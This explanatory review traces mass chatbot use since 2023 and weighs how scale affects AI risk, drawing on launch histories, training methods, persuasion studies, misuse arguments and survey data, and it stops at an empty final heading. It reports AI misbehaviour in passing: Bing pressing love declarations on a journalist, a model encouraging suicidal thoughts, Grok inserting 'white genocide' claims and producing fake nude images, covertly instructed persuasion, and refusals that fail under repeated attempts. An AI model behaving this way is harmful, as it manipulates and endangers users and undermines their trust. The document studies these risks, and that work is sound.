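# Mass use of chatbots for companionship and work since 2023, and what it means for AI risk

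## How chatbots reached a mass public in 2023

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The chatbots that spread around the world after 2022 run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to give good answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on a public web page on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, Google and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, released their own chatbots within four months. Apps that sell artificial friends and romantic partners, some of them older than ChatGPT, grew over the same period. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit.

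### From research preview to open access

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a test, calling it a free "research preview" and asking the public to report bad answers. The post also listed known faults, beginning with answers that sound plausible but are wrong. The release was part of what the company calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in stages so that developers and society can learn from each stage.

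On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive announced a chatbot named Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). Only a group of trusted testers could use it. The next day, Microsoft launched a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, with a waitlist for the public (Microsoft, 2023). It ran on a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT. Microsoft presented it as a better way to search and as help with small jobs, such as choosing a television, writing an email or planning a five-day trip to Hawaii.

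Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from about a week after the launch, reported that some early testers were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company "didn't fully envision", and that a few sessions had lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the replies could become repetitive or depart from the tone Microsoft had designed. In the best-known case, which Pringle (2023) described in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self". It replied with declarations of love and told him that he did not love his wife. He changed the subject several times, but the replies kept returning to love. Microsoft explained that long sessions confuse the model and that it tends to mirror the tone of the questions.

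GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March. ChatGPT's paying subscribers got it first, with a cap on use. OpenAI reported that the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in about the bottom tenth. Fortune (2023) also reported OpenAI's view that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation. People who used the chatbot for difficult work therefore had more to gain from the new model than people who used it for conversation. In the same week, Microsoft began adding an AI feature named Copilot to its word processor, spreadsheet and slide programs, according to Fortune (2023).

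Between 19 April and 10 May 2023, three large companies opened their chatbots to more or less anyone with an account. Snap had introduced My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers on 27 February (Snap, 2023, *Say Hi to My AI*), and extended it to every Snapchat user on 19 April (Sternlicht, 2023, *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*). Microsoft ended the Bing waitlist on 4 May, after more than half a billion chats in 90 days (Microsoft, 2023). Google had opened Bard by waitlist in the United States and Britain on 21 March, and on 10 May it ended the waitlist and made Bard available in over 180 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2023, *What's ahead for Bard*).

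### Predicting text, then learning from ratings

To make a chatbot, engineers first train a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the first n tokens. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The draw involves some chance because, as Hsiao and Collins (2023) explained to Google's users in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, always picking the most probable word would make for rather uncreative answers.

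A model at this stage is a poor assistant. Its training text contains correct and incorrect solutions and opinions of every kind, and a question in that text may be followed by an answer, a joke or ten more questions. Users need some skill in wording a request to get a useful reply.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), published eight months before ChatGPT appeared, describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3, an earlier language model, to follow instructions. The team hired 40 contractors, collected examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model answered about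 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and the team used the scores to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

Contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred the one trained this way about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the training cut the share of answers with invented information from 41% to 21%. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations to the training data in which its trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages.

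This training rewards answers that raters like, which can differ from good answers. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer replies because they looked more thorough. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

### One model, many characters

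The same system can draft an email and act as a friend because both jobs consist of continuing a text in a suitable voice. Shanahan and colleagues explain that developers usually place a hidden passage before the user's first message, which describes a character and may include sample dialogue. The model then produces what that character would be likely to write next. A passage describing a polite assistant leads to polite, helpful replies, and one describing a devoted girlfriend leads to affectionate ones. The training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews as well as manuals, so the model can draw on examples of almost any character. With GPT-4, OpenAI gave developers a "system" message for this purpose, in which they could set the task and style in plain words.

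The conversation then becomes part of the script, and a long one can outweigh the opening. On this account, the Bing episode can be explained without assuming that the model had hidden feelings. Two hours of leading questions created a scene that suited the rejected lover, a stock character in fiction. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's unsettled character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not settled on one, and if the player asks for the final answer a second time, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies.

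Their paper is a conceptual argument and deals mainly with models that have had no training on ratings, so it leaves open how firmly such training fixes the assistant's character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) later tried to measure this. The researchers instructed three freely downloadable models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference between characters ran along a single line, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and ghosts and bards towards the other. The default assistant sat close to the consultants. Coding and practical how-to questions kept the models there, while emotional disclosures and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings pulled them away. In one test with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. None of the three models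 ran ChatGPT, Bing or Bard in 2023, so the result applies to those products only by analogy. If it does apply, a chatbot's trained character is least stable in the conversations people turn to for comfort.

### Assistants and companions

Companies sell two broad kinds of chatbot. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Bard, are meant for any task. Companion apps are meant for friendship, romance or role play, and the best-known in 2023 were Replika and Character.AI.

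Replika came out in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had lost her best friend and fed his text messages into a chatbot because she wished she could speak with him, and New York Magazine traced the app to that prototype. By March 2023 the company gave its total as two million users, 250,000 of them paying, according to Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*. For $69.99 a year a user could make the chatbot a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. (The company had removed erotic role play the month before, which upset a good many of those users.)

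Character.AI, which Quartz dates to September 2022, lets people talk to characters that they or other users have written. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company. *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion* (Metz, 2023) reported that the site had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from under 10,000 several months earlier, and nearly 200 million a month by May. The company released a phone app on 24 May, and people downloaded it more than two million times in a week. *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (Axios, 2023) cited a company spokesperson who said the average visit lasted over 29 minutes, and a web analytics firm's estimate that people stayed at least three times as long as on ChatGPT. A fairly small group of devoted users could account for many of the visits. ChatGPT still had roughly ten times as many users as Character.AI.

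In practice, the two kinds of product already overlapped. A Character.AI user could have an imitation Elon Musk draft work emails or get grammar help from an English teacher character. Another character, named Psychologist, had received 30 million messages by early July 2023, although the site displayed a reminder that everything characters say is made up. Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, told Metz that this was worrying because a psychologist is by definition a trained professional and the character "almost certainly is not that". Chatbots built for other purposes could just as easily end up in personal conversations, as Bing's testers had found with a search tool. The makers of the chatbot Kuki told Tong that a quarter of its more than one billion messages had been sexual or romantic, even though they had designed it to deflect such advances.

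Snapchat's My AI is both an assistant and a companion. It suggested recipes and gift ideas, and it sat at the top of the list where users keep their conversations with friends. *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023) describes it as something to talk to much as users would talk to those friends. The product's label is therefore a poor guide to how a given person uses it. "Companionship use" is a more helpful term, meaning talking to any chatbot for company, emotional support or a relationship, whatever its maker intended.

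### Why so many people took it up so fast

ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and could follow requests worded as a person would put them to a colleague. Training on ratings had helped a good deal with the last of these, since users no longer had to word their requests as carefully. The conversational format and open access were new in November 2022, and they explain more of ChatGPT's reach than a sudden leap in the underlying technology does. According to OpenAI's launch post, the model family behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so the core of the system was already some months old when the public first used it.

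Later in 2023, companies put chatbots into products people already used. Microsoft added its Bing chatbot to the Edge browser and the Windows taskbar, which it said reached over half a billion customers a month. Google added a button that moved Bard's drafts into Gmail. Snap put My AI in Snapchat, which, according to Sternlicht, 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24 used. Snap had told the chatbot's first users not to share secrets with it or rely on it for advice, but then placed it above users' friends in the app.

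Figures for reach count everyone who could open a chatbot, including many who never did. Adding chatbots to existing products probably brought in people who would not have signed up for one on their own. It cannot explain the first wave of use, since ChatGPT and Character.AI both grew large as separate websites.

### Three kinds of risk

AI risk is a loose term, and Bengio and colleagues sort it into three classes.

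- **Malicious use** covers people who turn a system against others, for example to run scams, attack computer networks or get help with a biological weapon.
- **Malfunctions** are cases where the system itself fails or acts against its users' interests. They range from confident false answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.
- **Systemic risks** come from wide use across a society, even when each system works as its makers intended. The report's two headings here are the labour market and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them.

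Bing's declarations of love to Roose were a fairly harmless malfunction, since he was a journalist testing the product. The Psychologist character is harder to classify because the same conversations could contribute to two kinds of risk. Bad advice to one unhappy person would be a malfunction, while a gradual shift in where millions of people turn for help would be a systemic risk.

The report concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities. In 2023, however, the number of people using chatbots grew much faster than the chatbots' abilities did. This raises the question of whether mass use changes how large these risks are, or how soon developers and governments must deal with them. The answer may well differ by class of risk, because a weapons plot needs only one user, while a slow change in how a society thinks or works needs a great many.

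## Arguments that the number of users changes the risk

Four arguments connect the number of chatbot users to the size of AI risk. More users send more messages, which lead to more harmful replies. A flaw in a shared system can affect everyone who uses it. A larger group of users includes more people who want to do harm. A society that relies on AI for enough of its work and companionship may lose influence over its institutions. The arguments rest on separate premises, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

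### More messages, more harmful replies

The multiplication argument has two premises. Every message carries some small chance of a harmful reply, and growth in use adds messages faster than developers reduce that chance. If both are true, total harm rises with use. As a formula, the expected harm per week is

H = N × m × p × s

where N is the number of users, m the messages each of them sends in a week, p the chance that a reply is harmful, and s the average severity of the harm. With 100 million users, 20 messages a week and one harmful reply per million messages, people send two billion messages and receive 2,000 harmful replies every week. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, do a similar sum with a rate they measured on Claude, the assistant of the AI company Anthropic. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort the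 user's picture of reality.

The premise about growth can easily be false. Suppose the number of messages doubles every year while the error rate falls by 60%. Harm then changes by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 a year, and after three years the 2,000 harmful replies have become about 1,000, despite eight times as many messages. If the error rate falls by only 40% a year, the factor is 1.2 and the weekly figure climbs to about 3,500. Total harm shrinks only when the error rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. (Mass use can itself move the error rate, down if developers learn from the faults they see and up if competition makes them hurry.)

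Even in the worse case, each user is safer than before. If the growth comes from new users, the weekly rate falls from one harmful reply per 50,000 users to one per 230,000. That rate is what matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, though a health service that has to treat the people harmed should look at the total. Benefits multiply in the same way as harms, so the formula alone cannot show that mass use does more harm than good.

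Scale does weaken the tests that companies run before a release. As Jones, Tong and colleagues explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public sends billions a day. If prompt i has a chance pᵢ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply among n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

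If a fault occurs once in a million messages, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but it is practically certain to occur among two billion messages. Jones and colleagues therefore measured how likely a bad reply was for each prompt, including prompts that the model nearly always refused, and extended the trend among the ten riskiest to larger numbers of prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble what the public will send. That is a strong assumption for private troubles, since few test prompts are likely to read like messages from a person in crisis.

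The formula also multiplies averages, which are misleading when harm falls mostly on a few people. Suppose 1% of the 100 million users receive all 2,000 harmful replies. For them, one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and about one in ten will receive at least one harmful reply in a year. If the same replies were spread evenly across all users, about one in a thousand would. Adding 100 million users who only want help with code would halve the average rate of harmful replies, but just as many people would receive them.

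The true harm per message is higher than p × s if replies go wrong most often in the conversations where a wrong reply does the most damage. The difference is the covariance of error rate and severity (a measure of how far they rise and fall together). Two studies give some reason to expect this pattern. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures pull models away from their trained character. Sharma and colleagues found a potential to disempower the user in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software. If the pattern holds, the number of vulnerable users and the error rate in their conversations would be better guides to harm than the total number of users.

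### One flaw for everybody

The shared-failure argument concerns harmful replies that happen together, whereas multiplication treats them as separate accidents. The argument's premises are that many people rely on one system, or on systems built from the same parts, that a flaw in the system or parts reaches all of them, and that society copes less well with one huge failure than with many small ones. If these are true, concentration raises the risk even if the average quality of the systems stays the same.

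In one hypothetical case, 100 million people are divided among 1,000 independent chatbots. In another, they all use the same one. In both cases, each chatbot has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that affects all its users.

| | 1,000 independent systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Users of each system | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Expected number of people affected | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that nobody is affected | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
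| Chance that everybody is affected | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

With 1,000 independent systems, about ten will have the flaw, and users of the other 990 can notice the problem and offer help or an alternative. With one system, there is usually no problem, but occasionally the flaw affects every user and nobody is left outside to help. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but the choice matters if damage grows faster than the number of victims, for instance because hospitals and rival products could absorb a million cases but not a hundred million.

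A single system also has advantages. A company with 100 million users can pay for better testing than one with 100,000, and one repair reaches every user. If better testing cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of victims would fall tenfold, but a failure affecting every user would still be far more likely than with the independent systems.

Researchers call heavy reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing only one crop, which a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this reliance can do damage even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. The firms then hire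 in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

If two firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. A human evaluator would be less accurate but would judge the applicants independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly general conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would do better on average if they kept their human evaluators.

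The proof does not show how large the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit on it in a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) When every firm follows its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as in the best possible arrangement.

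The proof divides the people whom firms would hire in that best arrangement into two groups. Those in the first group have already gone to an earlier firm, so their value still counts towards the total. Those in the second are still available when their firm's turn comes. That firm could have hired someone as good, on average, by switching its source of advice. It preferred not to switch, so it must be doing at least as well without switching. One of the two groups holds at least half the value of the best arrangement.

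A loss of up to half is substantial, but the limit rules out a collapse. The theorem assumes, roughly, that any source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources violate this assumption badly enough, the loss has no limit. The theorem is therefore reassuring about ordinary errors in a shared system, but much less so about a serious flaw that pushes all its answers the wrong way.

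Both models count firms' losses. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked instead whether the systems that judge people all fail the same individuals. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would overlap for 1% of people. If the actual overlap is 3%, the measure is 3.

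In tests on US census records and German credit records, models trained on the same data generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two sets of models were almost equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs, models adapted from the same base model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In tests on text, the result depended on how they adapted the base model. These were small classifiers rather than chatbots, but the results show that sharing a base model does not always make models fail in the same cases.

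The premise that chatbots are independent of one another is doubtful, even for those made by rival companies. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the chatbot format, cites an experiment in which models from several developers were asked for a metaphor about time and all gave one of two answers. The paper attributes such similarity to overlapping training data and similar training methods. Giving the same metaphor is harmless and only weak evidence that rival chatbots share dangerous flaws, but it does suggest that there are fewer independent systems than brands.

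### One system that argues with millions

A shared system can also fail because someone changes it on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but a subtler change might have gone unseen. Its effect would depend on how persuasive chatbots are.

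A single conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The strongest models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 percentage points compared with a control group, and for one of them between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so a company could persuade its users nearly as well by giving one model the same instruction for all of them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations also changed whether people signed real petitions.

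The participants in these experiments, however, had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, which 3,160 people in three US states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

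Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a small effect whose margin of error just reaches zero. The single conversation with open persuasion moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who did see the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark of about 50 words persuades much less than a whole conversation. People with the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

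The trial counts against the idea that a company could quietly convert its users with one hidden instruction. It does not remove the worry about scale. A chatbot pushing 100 million voters in the same direction would gain a million votes from a shift of one point, whereas the leanings of 1,000 unrelated chatbots would partly cancel out. (The margin of error on that one point includes zero, so this is a possibility and not a forecast.)

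A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. When too few people were encountering the argument, Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, and the share who had encountered it rose from a third to 60% in three weeks. A company could make similar changes to its own home screen, and it could train the model to persuade, whereas the researchers only instructed it to. But the researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

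### More users, more would-be misusers

The access argument assumes that a small share of any population wants to do serious harm. Open access gives those people the same chatbot as everyone else, and the chatbot makes some of them more able to carry out their plans. Misuse therefore increases with the number of users.

How much risk additional users add depends on what was stopping would-be criminals before they had a chatbot. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a particular crime, or 100 people among 100 million users. If the crime takes a skill that one person in 10,000 has, the expected number of users both willing and able to commit it is 0.01. A chatbot that only saves experts time doesn't change that number, and ten times as many users would raise it only to 0.1. If the chatbot instead supplies the missing skill, so that one willing person in ten could succeed, the expected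 number becomes 10, and ten times as many users would raise it to 100.

Making convincing fake sexual images used to take some technical ability, and it is a clear example of a skill that the model now supplies. Ghosh and colleagues describe websites that turn an uploaded photograph of anyone into a fake nude, and people who had Grok undress someone in a picture by writing a request under that person's post. Almost anybody can now do this, so the numbers of offenders and victims can grow roughly with the number of users.

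It is less clear how the number of users affects the risk from biological weapons. Written instructions do not provide materials, a laboratory or practical skill, so access may matter little as long as chatbots only explain things. However, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. If chatbots came to give novices substantial help, the number of people able to attempt an attack would no longer depend on the number of trained biologists. One success could be a catastrophe, so even an expected number of successes well below one deserves attention.

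Safeguards reduce the danger by refusing harmful requests, but the more requests people make, the more likely it is that one gets through. Jones and colleagues found that a prompt which a model nearly always refuses can still occasionally produce useful instructions. If the chance is one in 1,000 per attempt, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such reply. A company that runs the chatbot on its own computers can look for repeated attempts and close the account, but it can't do this when people have downloaded the model.

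The number of users is the weak point in the argument about misuse. People who want to misuse a chatbot have more reason than most to seek it out, so they may be among the first to sign up, and the next hundred million users may include fewer of them. Adding a million ordinary users also doesn't make a criminal more capable. The criminal gets the tool when a developer opens a powerful model to the public, and that decision is equally dangerous if hardly anyone else signs up.

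### Losing influence by degrees

The argument about dependence is the one that requires a large number of users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version. It describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or deceiving anyone. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human wants fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
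2. People keep them in line partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can, for example, spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.
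6. If all the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to secure their own survival.

Firms serve people because people have money, and most people have money because firms pay them wages for work they need done. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments also need citizens, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them.

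Few people have friends with unlimited patience and affection, but AI can imitate both at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on more of the roles of friend, partner, adviser and therapist, which would give it more influence over which ideas spread through a culture. They say this is not obviously bad in itself. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

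Most of this concerns AI that replaces people, whereas a chatbot usually has a person using it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, connect the two cases by arguing that people will compete with people who use AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those users win because they are faster, but let the chatbot make value judgements they would not have made themselves, important work will express human values less and less, even though humans still do it. People's preferences may also shift. In a 28-day study that Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, daily personal conversations with ChatGPT made people less inclined to turn to other people for support.

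Critics dispute several of the steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, guesses that the scenario is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from extreme concentration of power or from AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a trustworthy AI might serve their interests better than they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* counters that even if each AI system does what its designers intend, an AI that faithfully serves a company or a government would still strengthen an institution that no longer needs the public. The disagreement is therefore about whom the AI serves, which for a chatbot means whether it is loyal to its user or to its maker.

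Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario every change reinforces the last and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have reacted to new technology with organised movements and political conflict, which can slow or reverse a trend. This seems to me the strongest objection, because step 5 shows only that trouble can spread, not that it will spread faster than people respond.

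*Gradual Disempowerment* answers that people's power to resist depends on their being needed. A strike has no force once machines can do the strikers' work. People would then have to act while they still have that power, and nobody knows whether the harm would be clear enough by then to make them do so.

The claim that disempowerment would be permanent also needs separate support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI, or handing over decisions for a time, does not amount to permanent disempowerment unless people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Present chatbot use falls far short of that, since users can close the app and employers can still hire people. Regaining influence could become harder, however, if workers stopped learning the skills that AI had taken over, or if firms that kept human staff went out of business.

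Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but can get where they want just as well with satellite positioning. For the same reason, the number of users is a poor measure of dependence. A few thousand officials who let a model set budgets could give up much more influence than a billion people asking for recipes.

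## Surveys and user counts since 2023

In February 2023, newspapers around the world reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The figure was an estimate that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS had made from web traffic, not a count published by OpenAI. Web traffic measures something different from OpenAI's later counts and from surveys that ask people about their own use. All of these sources show fast growth, but they differ widely on how many people use chatbots regularly, and most of all on how many use them for company.

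### How UBS arrived at 100 million

UBS took its data from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that ChatGPT had about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives a monthly estimate of 123 million unique visitors, up 116% in a month, which implies about 57 million in December. UBS treated each visitor as an active user.

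A unique visitor is usually a device or browser that loads a site at least once in the period. Someone who opened ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop could count as two visitors, and a family sharing one computer could count as one. The count also included people who looked at the page out of curiosity and people who couldn't get in because the site was too busy, which was common that winter. With 13 million visitors a day and 123 million over the month, the average visitor came on only about three days in January.

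Some reports also confused visitors with visits. OpenAI's website had 18 million visits in November, 304 million in December and 667 million in January, according to Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits*. A person who visited five times was counted five times. Wodecki's article gives another Similarweb figure, 266 million "total users" since launch. This was probably also a count of visits, because by the UBS estimate December and January had only 180 million visitors in total, even if nobody came in both months.

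The note became famous mainly for its comparison of ChatGPT with other apps. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reported that TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram took about two and a half years. The comparison slightly favors ChatGPT, because opening a web page takes less commitment than installing an app. But even if the true number was half the UBS estimate, about 60 million people after two months would still be exceptional growth.

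### OpenAI's own counts

OpenAI reports weekly active users, which it can count from its own records. This measure is stricter than monthly visitors because a person has to use the product in a given week to be counted. OpenAI did not announce 100 million weekly users until its developer conference in November 2023.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in August, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. The count had passed 800 million by October, according to Willison's notes on the chief executive's speech in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), and it reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". This collective figure may include people who use other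 OpenAI products but not ChatGPT. There are probably few of them, because Codex, the company's coding tool, had only a little over two million weekly users when OpenAI reported on it earlier that year.

Outsiders cannot check these counts. A person with separate accounts for work and home may be counted twice, and someone who sends one message in a week presumably counts the same as someone who sends a thousand. OpenAI also chooses which milestones to announce and how to word them. When ChatGPT passed one billion in 2026, the blog post quoted by CTV News called them "active users" without saying whether that meant weekly, monthly or some other period. In late July, The Information had reported that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had planned to reach that number.

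### What Americans told pollsters

Traffic data and company records don't cover people who don't use chatbots, so researchers need a survey of the whole population to study them. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses. In March 2023 it asked 10,701 adults about ChatGPT. Only 14% had used it, and 42% had never heard of it, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023).

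The survey's 14% figure is compatible with the UBS estimate. It amounts to about 36 million people in a country with roughly 260 million adults, while UBS counted visitors of all ages worldwide. Most adults had not used ChatGPT by then, and about a quarter of those who had tried it said it was not very useful or not useful at all.

By July the share had risen to 18% of 5,057 adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT*. Some of that rise may come from differences in the questions. The March figure covers only people who had used ChatGPT for entertainment, to learn something or for work, while the July figure covers anyone who had used it.

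| Use of ChatGPT | March 2023 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| For entertainment (adults who had heard of it) | 19% | 20% |
| To learn something (adults who had heard of it) | 14% | 19% |
| For tasks at work (employed adults who had heard of it) | 12% | 16% |
| All adults | 14% | 18% |

The share of all adults who had used ChatGPT for entertainment rose from about 11% in March to 15% in July, and the share who had used it for learning rose from about 8% to 14%. Entertainment use looks flat in the table because the percentages there cover only adults who had heard of ChatGPT, and that group grew from 58% to 73% of adults. Entertainment was at least as common a use as learning in both months. Entertainment use already differed greatly by age in March, when 31% of adults under 30 who had heard of ChatGPT had used it this way, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over.

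Pew Research Center has repeated the general question every year since, and its *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives the results by age.

| US adults who use ChatGPT | July 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| 18 to 29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| 30 to 49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 50 to 64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
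| 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The figures in the last column come from a different question. Until 2025 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT, "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" In 2026 it showed all respondents a list of chatbots and asked which ones they "ever use" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the old question and probably no to the new one. The change most likely makes the growth since 2025 look smaller than it was. It could also explain why use in the youngest group rose only three points, although a rise that small is within that group's margin of error.

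Between March 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI's count of weekly users grew by 80%, from 500 million to 900 million. Over nearly the same months, Pew's figure for the share of American adults who use ChatGPT grew by less than a third. Much of OpenAI's growth must have come from other countries, from teenagers, or from existing users who began to come back every week, which can raise the weekly count without raising Pew's figure.

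In February 2026, 49% of US adults used a chatbot of any kind. The most common purpose was looking for information, which 42% of adults did, and 38% of employed adults used a chatbot for tasks at work. A quarter of adults used one for fun, and a fifth for medical advice.

### Counting companionship

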